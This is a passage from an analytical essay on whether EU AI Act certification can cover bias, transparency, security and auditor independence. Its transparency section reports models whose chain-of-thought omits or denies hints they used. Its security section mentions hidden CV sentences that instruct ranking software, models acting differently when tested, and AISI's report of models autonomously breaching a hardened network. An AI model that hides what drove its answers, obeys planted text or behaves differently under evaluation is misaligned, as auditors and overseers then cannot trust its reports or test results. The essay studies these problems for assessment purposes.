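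The AI Act created one such exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's Digital Omnibus replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other AI systems and models. The Milan company and an employer that buys its software can therefore both use data on ethnic origin to look for bias in the software. Under Recital 9, providers should be able to do this while they prepare for the high-risk duties. Providers of high-risk systems have to examine their data for bias anyway, but Article 4a does not require anyone else to do so.

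The company may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must limit re-use, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

These safeguards protect applicants, but they could make certification harder. The data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", which, if read literally, excludes an outside auditor. It might even exclude a notified body, although Annex VII gives notified bodies full access to test data where relevant. The company could argue that an auditor who works under its instructions is not another party, but such an auditor would hardly be independent. A certifier could instead give the company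 a program that calculates the rates and returns only totals, but the certifier would then have to trust that the company had recorded each applicant's group correctly. Deletion is also a problem, because an auditor who arrives a year later may find the totals but no records to check them against.

Even a company that may lawfully ask applicants about their ethnic origin cannot make them answer. If 300 of 1,000 applicants decline, and the software selects those 300 at an unusual rate, the ratio calculated from the other 700 could be badly misleading.

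### Overlapping groups

Software can treat women and men equally, and Black and white applicants equally, but still treat Black women badly. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the software selects 30 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. It selects 40% of men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so the ratio of selection rates is 1 for both sex and race. But it selects Black women at only 60% of the rate for Black men or white women.

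A certification scheme can require results for every combination of demographic characteristics, but two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups and two disability categories already make 60 groups, many of them too small to test reliably.

EU law has been slow to recognise discrimination based on a combination of grounds. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a combination of age and sexual orientation could not amount to discrimination under the EU's employment equality directive if neither ground did so separately. The 2023 pay transparency directive recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another ground, but only for pay. A certifier that tested only for what the courts have clearly prohibited might therefore never check how a system treats Black women as a group.

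### EU discrimination law has no single number

The EU has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Statistics can help prove that a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage, but courts decide case by case how large the gap must be.

The British case *Seymour-Smith*, which the Court of Justice decided in 1999, shows that a ratio would do little to settle whether a rule discriminates. Employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court thought these figures did not on their face show a considerable difference, but added that a less than considerable gap could still be evidence of sex discrimination if it persisted for a long time.

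Women met the condition at 89% of the men's rate, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men failed to meet it, so men were excluded at only 73% of the women's rate, which would fail the same rule. A scheme would therefore have to specify whether its ratio compares success rates or failure rates, and its choice would not bind any court.

*Standardised bias?* argues that standards bodies find it hard to agree on bias and fairness because both are highly contested, even in technical fields. Discrimination law deals with the same disagreement by leaving room to argue about the facts of each case, and a pass mark for fairness would remove much of that room.

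### New York City's compulsory bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, more than three years ago.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

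The auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The published summary must give the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each category, the source of the data, and the number whose category is unknown. The auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must not guess anyone's race or sex from other information.

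The median can be a poor guide to how employers use a ranking. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women score above it, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, and that group includes 7% of the men and 3% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. The published audit would show only the 0.82 ratio.

New York City's bias audit law does not require audits to cover age or disability, or to measure error rates or predictive value. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of the law's first months, calls them "disparate impact audits" because they look for only one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups. The law also sets no pass mark, so a tool cannot fail the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, tells employers that the law does not require them to act on a bad result, although other laws still prohibit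 discrimination. In ISO's terms, this is an audit without a requirement on the result.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law or may be outside its scope, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that description, and outsiders cannot see how a recruiter weighs a score.

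Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. These results are little evidence that hiring tools in general treat the groups fairly equally, because an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law did not apply, and publish nothing.

### How the city enforced it

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the department's system for enforcing the law was ineffective.

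The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has yet established that the potential violations were actual ones,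 but the gap between 1 and 17 shows that checking even a simple ratio requires a competent reviewer with a fixed procedure.

The sample also included only companies that had published something, so it provides no evidence about the much larger number that had published nothing, which may include the worst cases.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because so few complaints could reach it. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller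 had found.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

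Some states that have legislated since have not adopted the audit requirement. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires disclosure and notice instead of an audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Employers there can still benefit from testing, because courts may consider it as evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited them. Both states let employers choose how to test and leave a court or agency to judge the result afterwards.

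### The European and Indian standards

The EU's planned standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. JTC 21's experts worked through it at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026, and the German edition of the draft is dated November. If the national bodies respond favourably, the accelerated procedure that CEN-CENELEC adopted in 2025 could allow the standard to skip the formal vote.

The draft defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it covers bias in the data used to develop, train or assess a system, and bias caused by algorithmic choices. For the Milan company, bias in the data could come from a shortage of women among past hires, and algorithmic bias from choosing to train the software for the best average accuracy, which gives small groups little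 weight. A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers dataset quality, including how to measure whether datasets are representative.

According to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the standard's scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Suppose the Milan company deliberately gives a higher rank to applicants with no gaps in their employment, which tends to disadvantage women who have taken time off for children. The company could argue that this disadvantage is outside the standard because it wants the rule. But in EU law indirect discrimination does not depend on intention, and the AI Act requires providers to look for any bias likely to lead to prohibited discrimination. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, which supports a narrower reading: a provider cannot exclude unlawful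 bias by writing it into the specification. That reading fits the law better, and the final text should make it explicit.

Under the voluntary fairness standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the assessor determines how serious the risk of bias is, sets thresholds for the chosen fairness metrics, and then tests the system against them in different scenarios. Unlike New York's law, the standard produces a result that a system can fail. But the thresholds depend on the assessment, so two systems with similar ratings may have met different thresholds. A developer that assesses its own system can also choose thresholds it expects the system to meet.

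### What a certifier can verify

Supporters of certification can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a limited fairness certificate is useful. A certifier can verify that the provider chose a fairness measure for stated reasons, calculated it correctly and disclosed the result, without having to decide which measure is fair.

For the Milan company, the certifier would require a written plan before the test. The plan would name the groups, the measure, the data and the largest gap the company considers acceptable, and justify each choice. The certifier would check that the data resembled the jobs for which customers use the software, recalculate the figures from the records and confirm that the company had published them all. A certificate might then state that the software selected women at 0.86 times the rate for men in 12,000 applications for office jobs in Italy, and that nobody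 tested for differences by ethnic origin.

This would correct several of the faults in New York. Setting the plan beforehand would stop the company from choosing a measure after seeing the results. Requiring a ratio at the cut-off that employers actually use would reveal the gap among the top 5%. The Comptroller's 17 potential violations mostly concern things a competent certifier could check. Certification would not help with employers that decide the law does not apply to them, because they would never seek a certificate.

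The requirement to give reasons is the weakest part. A certifier can check a factual reason, such as the claim that nobody can calculate the error rates. It is less able to judge a company that prefers equal predictive value because its customers care most about the quality of the people they interview. Almost any company can write a paragraph defending the measure that suits it. A scheme could limit this by requiring companies to report the other measures next to the chosen one wherever the data allow, so that readers can see what the company gave up. No certifier can settle who should choose the measure, because that is a question of legitimacy.

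The certificate would also not settle whether a ratio of 0.86 is lawful, since that depends on the job and the employer's reasons. Equality bodies are preparing to take up such questions. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide written for them, has sections on whether standards will decide when AI is too biased and on the technical documentation for high-risk systems. A rejected applicant could use a certified ratio as evidence against the employer, and the employer could cite the same certificate to show it had checked for bias.

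## Can transparency and security be certified?

Suppose the Milan company's CV-ranking software tells a recruiter that an applicant ranks near the bottom because she has only two years' experience. A certifier assessing whether the software is "transparent" could check whether the company has documented how the software ranks applicants, whether short experience actually lowered this applicant's rank, or whether the recruiter understands the explanation. Software can pass one of these checks and fail the others. For example, the company may fully document a feature that gives false reasons, and the recruiter may understand those reasons without knowing they are false.

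| What the certifier checks | How to test it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and logs exist | Compare them with a list, then stage known events and look for them in the logs | Whether the documents are true and useful |
| The explanation matches what the system did | Change the factor that the explanation names and run the system again | Whether anyone understands the explanation |
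| The intended reader understands | Ask such readers questions that have right answers, and compare them with people who saw no explanation | Whether the explanation is true |

### What the AI Act asks for

Articles 11 to 13 are mainly about documents and records. The technical documentation under Article 11 is for authorities and notified bodies. The logs under Article 12 should help people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

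Article 13 goes further by requiring the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also be correct, complete and comprehensible to deployers. An assessor cannot judge correctness or comprehensibility just by checking that the instructions exist, but the article sets no test for either. The instructions need to describe how the system can help explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider has some room to argue that this requirement does not apply.

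None of these articles requires the Milan company to explain anything to applicants. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. Here the deployer is the employer, so the conformity assessment does not cover this duty. But an employer that receives only a ranking from the software can explain little to applicants.

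The European standards meant to fill in the detail are late. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three drafts as still in development in July: prEN 18229-1 on logging, prEN 18229-2 on transparency and prEN 18229-3 on human oversight. In its original 2023 request, the Commission asked for a logging standard that would make systems traceable throughout their life, and a transparency standard that would take account of what different kinds of user need to know. Two international documents are already available, a taxonomy of transparency (ISO/IEC 12792) and a technical specification on approaches to explainability (ISO/IEC TS 6254). They can help a provider decide what to disclose, but a taxonomy does not define how transparent a system must be to pass an assessment.

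Logging is the part of transparency that comes closest to a pass-or-fail test. An assessor could have 50 volunteers, some of them on the list of banned fans, walk past the Tallinn company's stadium cameras, then give only the logs to a colleague who was not there. The colleague would try to work out when the cameras were running, which images led to a match and who confirmed each match. If she got three of the 50 wrong, the assessor could find out what the logs had left out. Even perfect logs would not show why the software matched two faces.

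### Does the explanation match what the system did?

Researchers call this property faithfulness. It is fairly easy to test in software that ranks applicants on a fixed list of characteristics. The certifier changes the rejected applicant's experience from two years to six and runs the software again. If her rank does not change, the explanation was probably wrong. An explanation such as "with four years' experience you would have made the shortlist" is even easier to test, because it is a prediction that the certifier can check exactly. If 24 of 300 such predictions failed, the certifier could report a failure rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 12%.

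The test has limits even here, because changing one characteristic can create an impossible applicant, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years' experience, and the software's response to that applicant may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

Language models are harder to test because their explanations are in ordinary prose. Many produce reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, but it may omit the factors that most influenced that answer.

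The usual test is to add a hint to a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked again after adding that a Stanford professor favoured a different answer, chosen at random. It looked only at cases where the model switched to the professor's answer, since the hint had probably caused the switch. A common way to score such cases is to count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

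The results are mixed. According to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), models trained to reason at length acknowledge such cues significantly more often than other models do. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) finds that models systematically underreport them, and cites earlier work in which models denied seeing any hint while using it. A single faithfulness score for a model can also mislead, because faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, according to earlier work cited in *Lie to Me* (2026).

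The score also depends on what testers count. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 200 times. In 80 cases its reasoning gives the professor's opinion as a reason, and in another 70 it mentions the professor only while checking an answer it has already reached. The model scores 40% if testers count only the first 80 cases, and 75% if they count any mention of the professor.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the scoring can err in both directions. A model can mention a hint it did not use, and reasoning that omits a hint it did use may be incomplete without being false. The second point is fair about the meaning of "faithful", but it is less reassuring to a rejected applicant if the omitted factor decided the result.

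These studies used models that are older or much smaller than today's best, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. Scores will probably still depend on test design. A certifier could still report a score for a named test, as long as readers know that it covers only the influences the tester thought of planting. If the Milan company's software favoured graduates of one university and never mentioned it, a test that planted professors' opinions would not reveal that.

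### Does the reader understand it?

According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies of explanations typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they know when to trust the system, or how much they believe they understand and trust it. Asking people what they believe is the cheapest method, and a company looking for a good result would probably choose it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01, but these ratings don't show that anyone understood more.

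Experiments that measure actual understanding are less encouraging. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) is the closest to the Milan company's case, because its participants were human resources managers using a system that recommends job applicants. Explanations did not consistently improve the managers' objective understanding, and some made it worse. Explanations that translated the system's decision rules into human-sounding reasons did not help even managers who knew a lot about AI.

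The type of explanation matters too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) used a task based on housing data to compare three types of explanation with giving none. The first type scored the importance of each characteristic. The second named a single value that would have changed the result, such as a floor area of 95 square metres, and the third gave a range of such values, for example 90 to 110. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding.

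*A Comprehensive Perspective* describes an earlier study in which more than 1,500 participants were more likely to accept a model's recommendation when it came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong. A certifier who measured only trust would have counted this as a success, although misplaced trust can do harm.

The Milan company could test understanding by showing recruiters two applicants and asking which one the software would rank higher, or whether a particular change would put someone on the shortlist. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) provides a model: it scored 316 people on how well they understood explanations for credit decisions, and separately asked how easy the explanations seemed. If 60% of recruiters without an explanation answered correctly and the company hoped an explanation would raise this to 75%, it would need about 150 recruiters in each group to have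 an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That assumes one question per recruiter, so a longer test could use fewer people. Many companies could afford such a trial, but the result would apply only to recruiters like those who took part.

A more faithful explanation can also be harder to understand. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites research in which, for some datasets, people understood more correct explanations less well, possibly because those explanations were more complex. A company that simplifies an explanation until recruiters pass the comprehension test may therefore make it less faithful. A certifier should test the same version of the explanation for both faithfulness and understanding.

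### How Common Criteria certification works

Security certifiers have a much longer record, which matters for AI because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance. The article lists attacks specific to AI, including tampering with training data and crafting inputs that make a model err, but it requires only an "appropriate" level of protection. Portail Qualité also listed prEN 18282, the standard meant to add detail, as still under development.

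Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. If the Hamburg company wanted a certificate for the passport reader in its airport gate, it would first write a security target. This document defines which parts of the product the evaluation covers, the threats they must withstand, the security functions that counter those threats, and the assumptions about where people will use the product. The company could base its security target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.

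The company also picks an assurance level from 1 to 7, which determines how much evidence the evaluators examine and how thoroughly. The level does not measure how secure the product is, so a product with a narrow security target can reach a high level even if the evaluation leaves out important threats.

A licensed laboratory then checks the design and tries to break the product. It rates each attack by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment the attack requires. In the scheme's general method, an attack with fewer than 10 points requires only a "basic" attacker, one with 10 to 13 points an "enhanced-basic" attacker, one with 14 to 19 a "moderate" attacker, and one with 20 to 24 a "high" attacker. A product claimed to resist moderate attackers fails if the laboratory finds a practical attack worth 19 points or less. A government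 body reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue the certificate.

### How certified products have failed

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300, that its sellers advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The protection profile required terminals to detect or counter any device added to capture customers' PINs. But a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. The terminal also had a rear compartment with room for the tapping device.

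A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or certified the result. The British banks' association that ran the scheme called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a difference few shopkeepers would notice. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory had done the evaluation or get the report. The requirement was clear enough in this case, so the failure lay in how people applied it.

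The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect encryption keys, failed for a different reason. Its evaluation did not cover the banking software that ran on it and controlled which keys it released. The device itself had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment, and its case contained tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

That software would export a strong 112-bit key only if it was encrypted under another 112-bit key. Without opening the case, an attacker could have the device generate two weak 56-bit keys, find each by trying every possibility, and join them into one 112-bit key. Finding the two halves separately takes at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ guesses, whereas guessing a whole key could take 2¹¹². The attacker could then have the device export its other keys under the joined key and decrypt them all.

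In both cases, a better evaluation might have caught the fault. The ROCA flaw is more worrying, because it was in the certified part of the product. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues showed that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys for at least five years. An RSA key is safe only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it. To save time, Infineon's software chose primes of the form

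p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes. This left far fewer possibilities than a random choice would have. The researchers estimated that an attacker could break a 1,024-bit key for at most about $80 of rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key for at most about $40,000. They could recognise a weak key from its public half alone. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on some 750,000 identity cards.

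Some of the affected chips had been certified under Common Criteria at level 5 with additional requirements, a level that involves examining the design closely. The evaluators had presumably checked that the keys were long enough and that the chips resisted the known attacks, but nobody had yet published this attack.

### What a pass proves

Statistical testing does not solve this problem. If the Hamburg gate makes no errors with 300 ordinary travellers, a laboratory can put a limit on its error rate, because future travellers will resemble the ones in the test. But an attacker, unlike an ordinary traveller, looks for the one input that works and then uses it every time, so a system that survives 10,000 random attacks may still fail against the first carefully designed one. A pass shows that the product resisted the attacks the laboratory tried with the time and skill it had.

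That evidence gets weaker as attackers improve. *Assurance and Sustainability*, a 2020 chapter by the security researcher Ross Anderson, gives the example of bank vaults certified to resist attack for ten minutes. A modern angle grinder can get through them in much less time. Insurers' laboratories in Germany and some other countries have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, while American ones seem reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

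Flaws in learned models are harder to locate and correct than flaws in ordinary software, where an evaluator can often point to the faulty line of code and an engineer can fix it. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of parameters, and no single parameter is at fault. Retraining the network to resist one attack can leave it vulnerable to a slight variation of that attack, or make it worse at its normal task.

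For one narrow kind of attack, mathematicians can offer a guarantee that ordinary penetration testing cannot. In a method that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and goes with the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of noisy copies give the same answer, no change to the image smaller than

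R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R measures the total change across all the pixel values.

For the stadium cameras, if σ is 0.5 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies agree, then R is 0.64. A small colour photograph of a face, 112 pixels on each side, has 37,632 values. Spread evenly, a change of 0.64 would alter each value by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in a normal image file, which is too little to see. A patterned scarf that altered just 1,000 of the values by half the scale would cause a total change of 15.8, about 25 times the guaranteed limit, so the guarantee would not cover it.

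Text has no equally useful measure of a small change. One extra sentence hidden in a CV could be harmless, or it could instruct the Milan company's software to rank the applicant first. A laboratory can try thousands of such sentences without knowing how many it missed. Some AI models also show signs of recognising tests and may behave differently in real use, which makes the results of fixed tests less reliable.

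### Do ratings of attackers still hold?

Attack ratings are based on the assumptions that skill is scarce and time is expensive. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that AI is undermining both. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

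AISI built the network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find a way in when nobody had deliberately left one. The models had access to the network but no password for the systems on it, and they had to take control of the research department's computers.

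*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. In April, the best model had completed AISI's earlier, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the new test to last "for a lot longer".

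The test was easier than a real attack, according to Zorz, mainly because no security staff were watching the network, an important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help.

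The safeguards may not stop attackers for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. In tests during 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models. A later comparison found a narrower gap, but it does not show whether open models will match the latest advances.

The table applies Common Criteria's points to an invented attack on a certified product. The last column assumes that a model could do for this product what GPT-6.2 Astra did in Zero Energy, and that an unskilled person could use the model.

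| Factor | Human expert | Unskilled person with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months: 7 points | Less than a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents: 3 | Restricted documents: 3 |
| Access to the product | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 17 (moderate attacker) | 4 (basic attacker) |

The product has not changed, but an attack that once needed a moderate attacker now needs only a basic one. A model that anyone can buy would probably count as standard equipment and add no points. This is an illustration, because AISI did not test a certified product or measure how much the models help a human attacker. The score would also drop less for a smart card if the attacker had to obtain the card and probe it with special equipment, because those requirements would still add points.

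Difficulty ratings still distinguish between attacks, and the factors in them remain sensible. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the tasks rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite". But a rating can no longer be assumed to stay accurate for the several years that a certificate may last. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the progress of these models as changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

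A certificate could address this by stating the date of the rating and the AI models the laboratory used. Murdoch and colleagues had already recommended recertification whenever criminals' abilities advance. AI also makes recertification cheaper. Monthly runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $2,000 a year, although the laboratory would still need staff to prepare the tests and access to models without safeguards. The results would show whether a product resists current tools, which is more useful to a buyer than a rating from three years ago.

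### Counting the Cyber Resilience Act towards the AI Act

Some providers can meet the AI Act's security requirement through another law. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, with 11 December 2027 as the start date for its main duties. The EU's Digital Omnibus added Article 42(3) to the AI Act. Under this provision, a high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

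Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule. According to Recital 19, the legislators repeated it to make it more visible and did not intend to change how the two laws interact. The rule's aim is sensible, because the Tallinn company should not have to prove twice that its cameras install updates securely.

A provider could misread the new paragraph, Article 42(3), as a complete exemption, because it refers only to the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act and does not repeat the limit in recital 19. Under that recital, a system gets credit only to the extent that its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the requirements of Article 15. If the Tallinn company's declaration dealt with passwords, encryption and updates but not with patterned scarves, it should not count for attacks on the face-matching model. The credit also does not extend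 to accuracy or to robustness against ordinary errors, which Article 15 requires as well.

Early standards may not help much with the gap. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first one in November 2026. That standard sets out general principles for managing security over the life of products ranging from door locks to web browsers, and more than 30 others are on the way. A company could follow these principles carefully without ever testing whether someone can fool its model. Those tests fit more obviously under prEN 18282, but a provider that relies on Article 42(3) may see little reason to apply it. A notified body or market surveillance authority should therefore ask which attacks on the model the declaration covers.

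Many providers also cannot use the shortcut. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices that have their own EU rules, which probably excludes the Utrecht company's triage tool. It also generally does not cover software that customers use only as an online service, so whether it covers the Milan company's software could depend on how the company delivers its rankings.

### Certifying how quickly a company repairs faults

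If no laboratory can certify that a system is invulnerable, it may be better to certify how the company responds when someone finds a weakness. Anderson argued in *Assurance and Sustainability* that security assurance increasingly depends on how long and how diligently the seller will keep repairing the product. He thought most people would find it quaint to trust a device because someone had paid a laboratory $100,000 to test it five years earlier.

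Repair times matter because the average number of known but unrepaired faults equals the number found per day multiplied by the average number of days a repair takes. If people find 24 faults a year in the Hamburg gate and the company takes 60 days to repair each, about four are open at any time. At ten days each, the average falls to 0.7. But if AI tools raise the number found to 240 a year, the average rises to 6.6, and the company would have to repair each fault in one day to return to 0.7.

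Such an increase has already begun in widely used software. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that major companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update. The project behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such vulnerabilities.

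A certifier can verify much of this without predicting what attackers will do. It could check how long the company took to repair each fault reported in the past year, and whether the repair worked. It could also submit a report of its own and time the response. A scheme might require companies to repair serious faults within seven days and others within 30, and to commit to supporting the product for a stated number of years.

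Companies could manipulate these figures. A company that never looks for faults will have few to repair, and one that labels serious faults as minor will meet its deadlines more easily. The certifier would have to run its own attacks to see whether the company's records are plausible, and check how the company grades severity. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and evaluation*, warn that certification can easily become "security theatre", and this could happen even with a tidy procedure for handling reports.

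A deadline is not enough to ensure that a learned model is repaired properly. If the Milan company blocks one hidden sentence that raised an applicant's rank, a slightly different sentence may still work. The certifier should try variations on the original attack and repeat the accuracy and fairness tests in case the repair has changed the rankings. A major repair may need a new conformity assessment, so the company would be wise to plan for emergency repairs in the first one.

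Finally, the repair has to reach the people who use the product. Murdoch and colleagues return to a distinction in a 1970 American report on military computers between certifying a design and certifying an installation, which includes the procedures of the organisation that runs it. If the Hamburg company releases a repair within three days but the Lyon airport installs updates twice a year, the gates could stay vulnerable for months. The maker's certificate would still be accurate, so the airport would need its own deadline for installing updates, and someone would have to check that the airport met it.

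## Does a certifier paid by its client stay independent?

A certifier that tests the Hamburg company's repairs or recalculates the Milan company's hiring figures is paid by the company it assesses. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body normally chooses one, contracts with it and pays its fees. The notified body can refuse the certificate, but it then risks losing the client's future audits, renewals and work on new products. A certifier known to be lenient may also attract companies that expect difficulty getting certified elsewhere.

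A bad certificate does not prove that the certifier gave in to this conflict of interest. Its staff may have lacked the skill or care to find the fault. Or the fault may have been outside the scope of the work, as with the IBM 4758, whose evaluators never examined the banking software. Changing who pays the certifier would help only if the problem was a lack of independence.

### A field experiment with pollution auditors

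The best evidence on client-paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire a private firm every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

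The existing system had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certification. But many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.

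The sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly selected about half for the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
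- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, as above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it.

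| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
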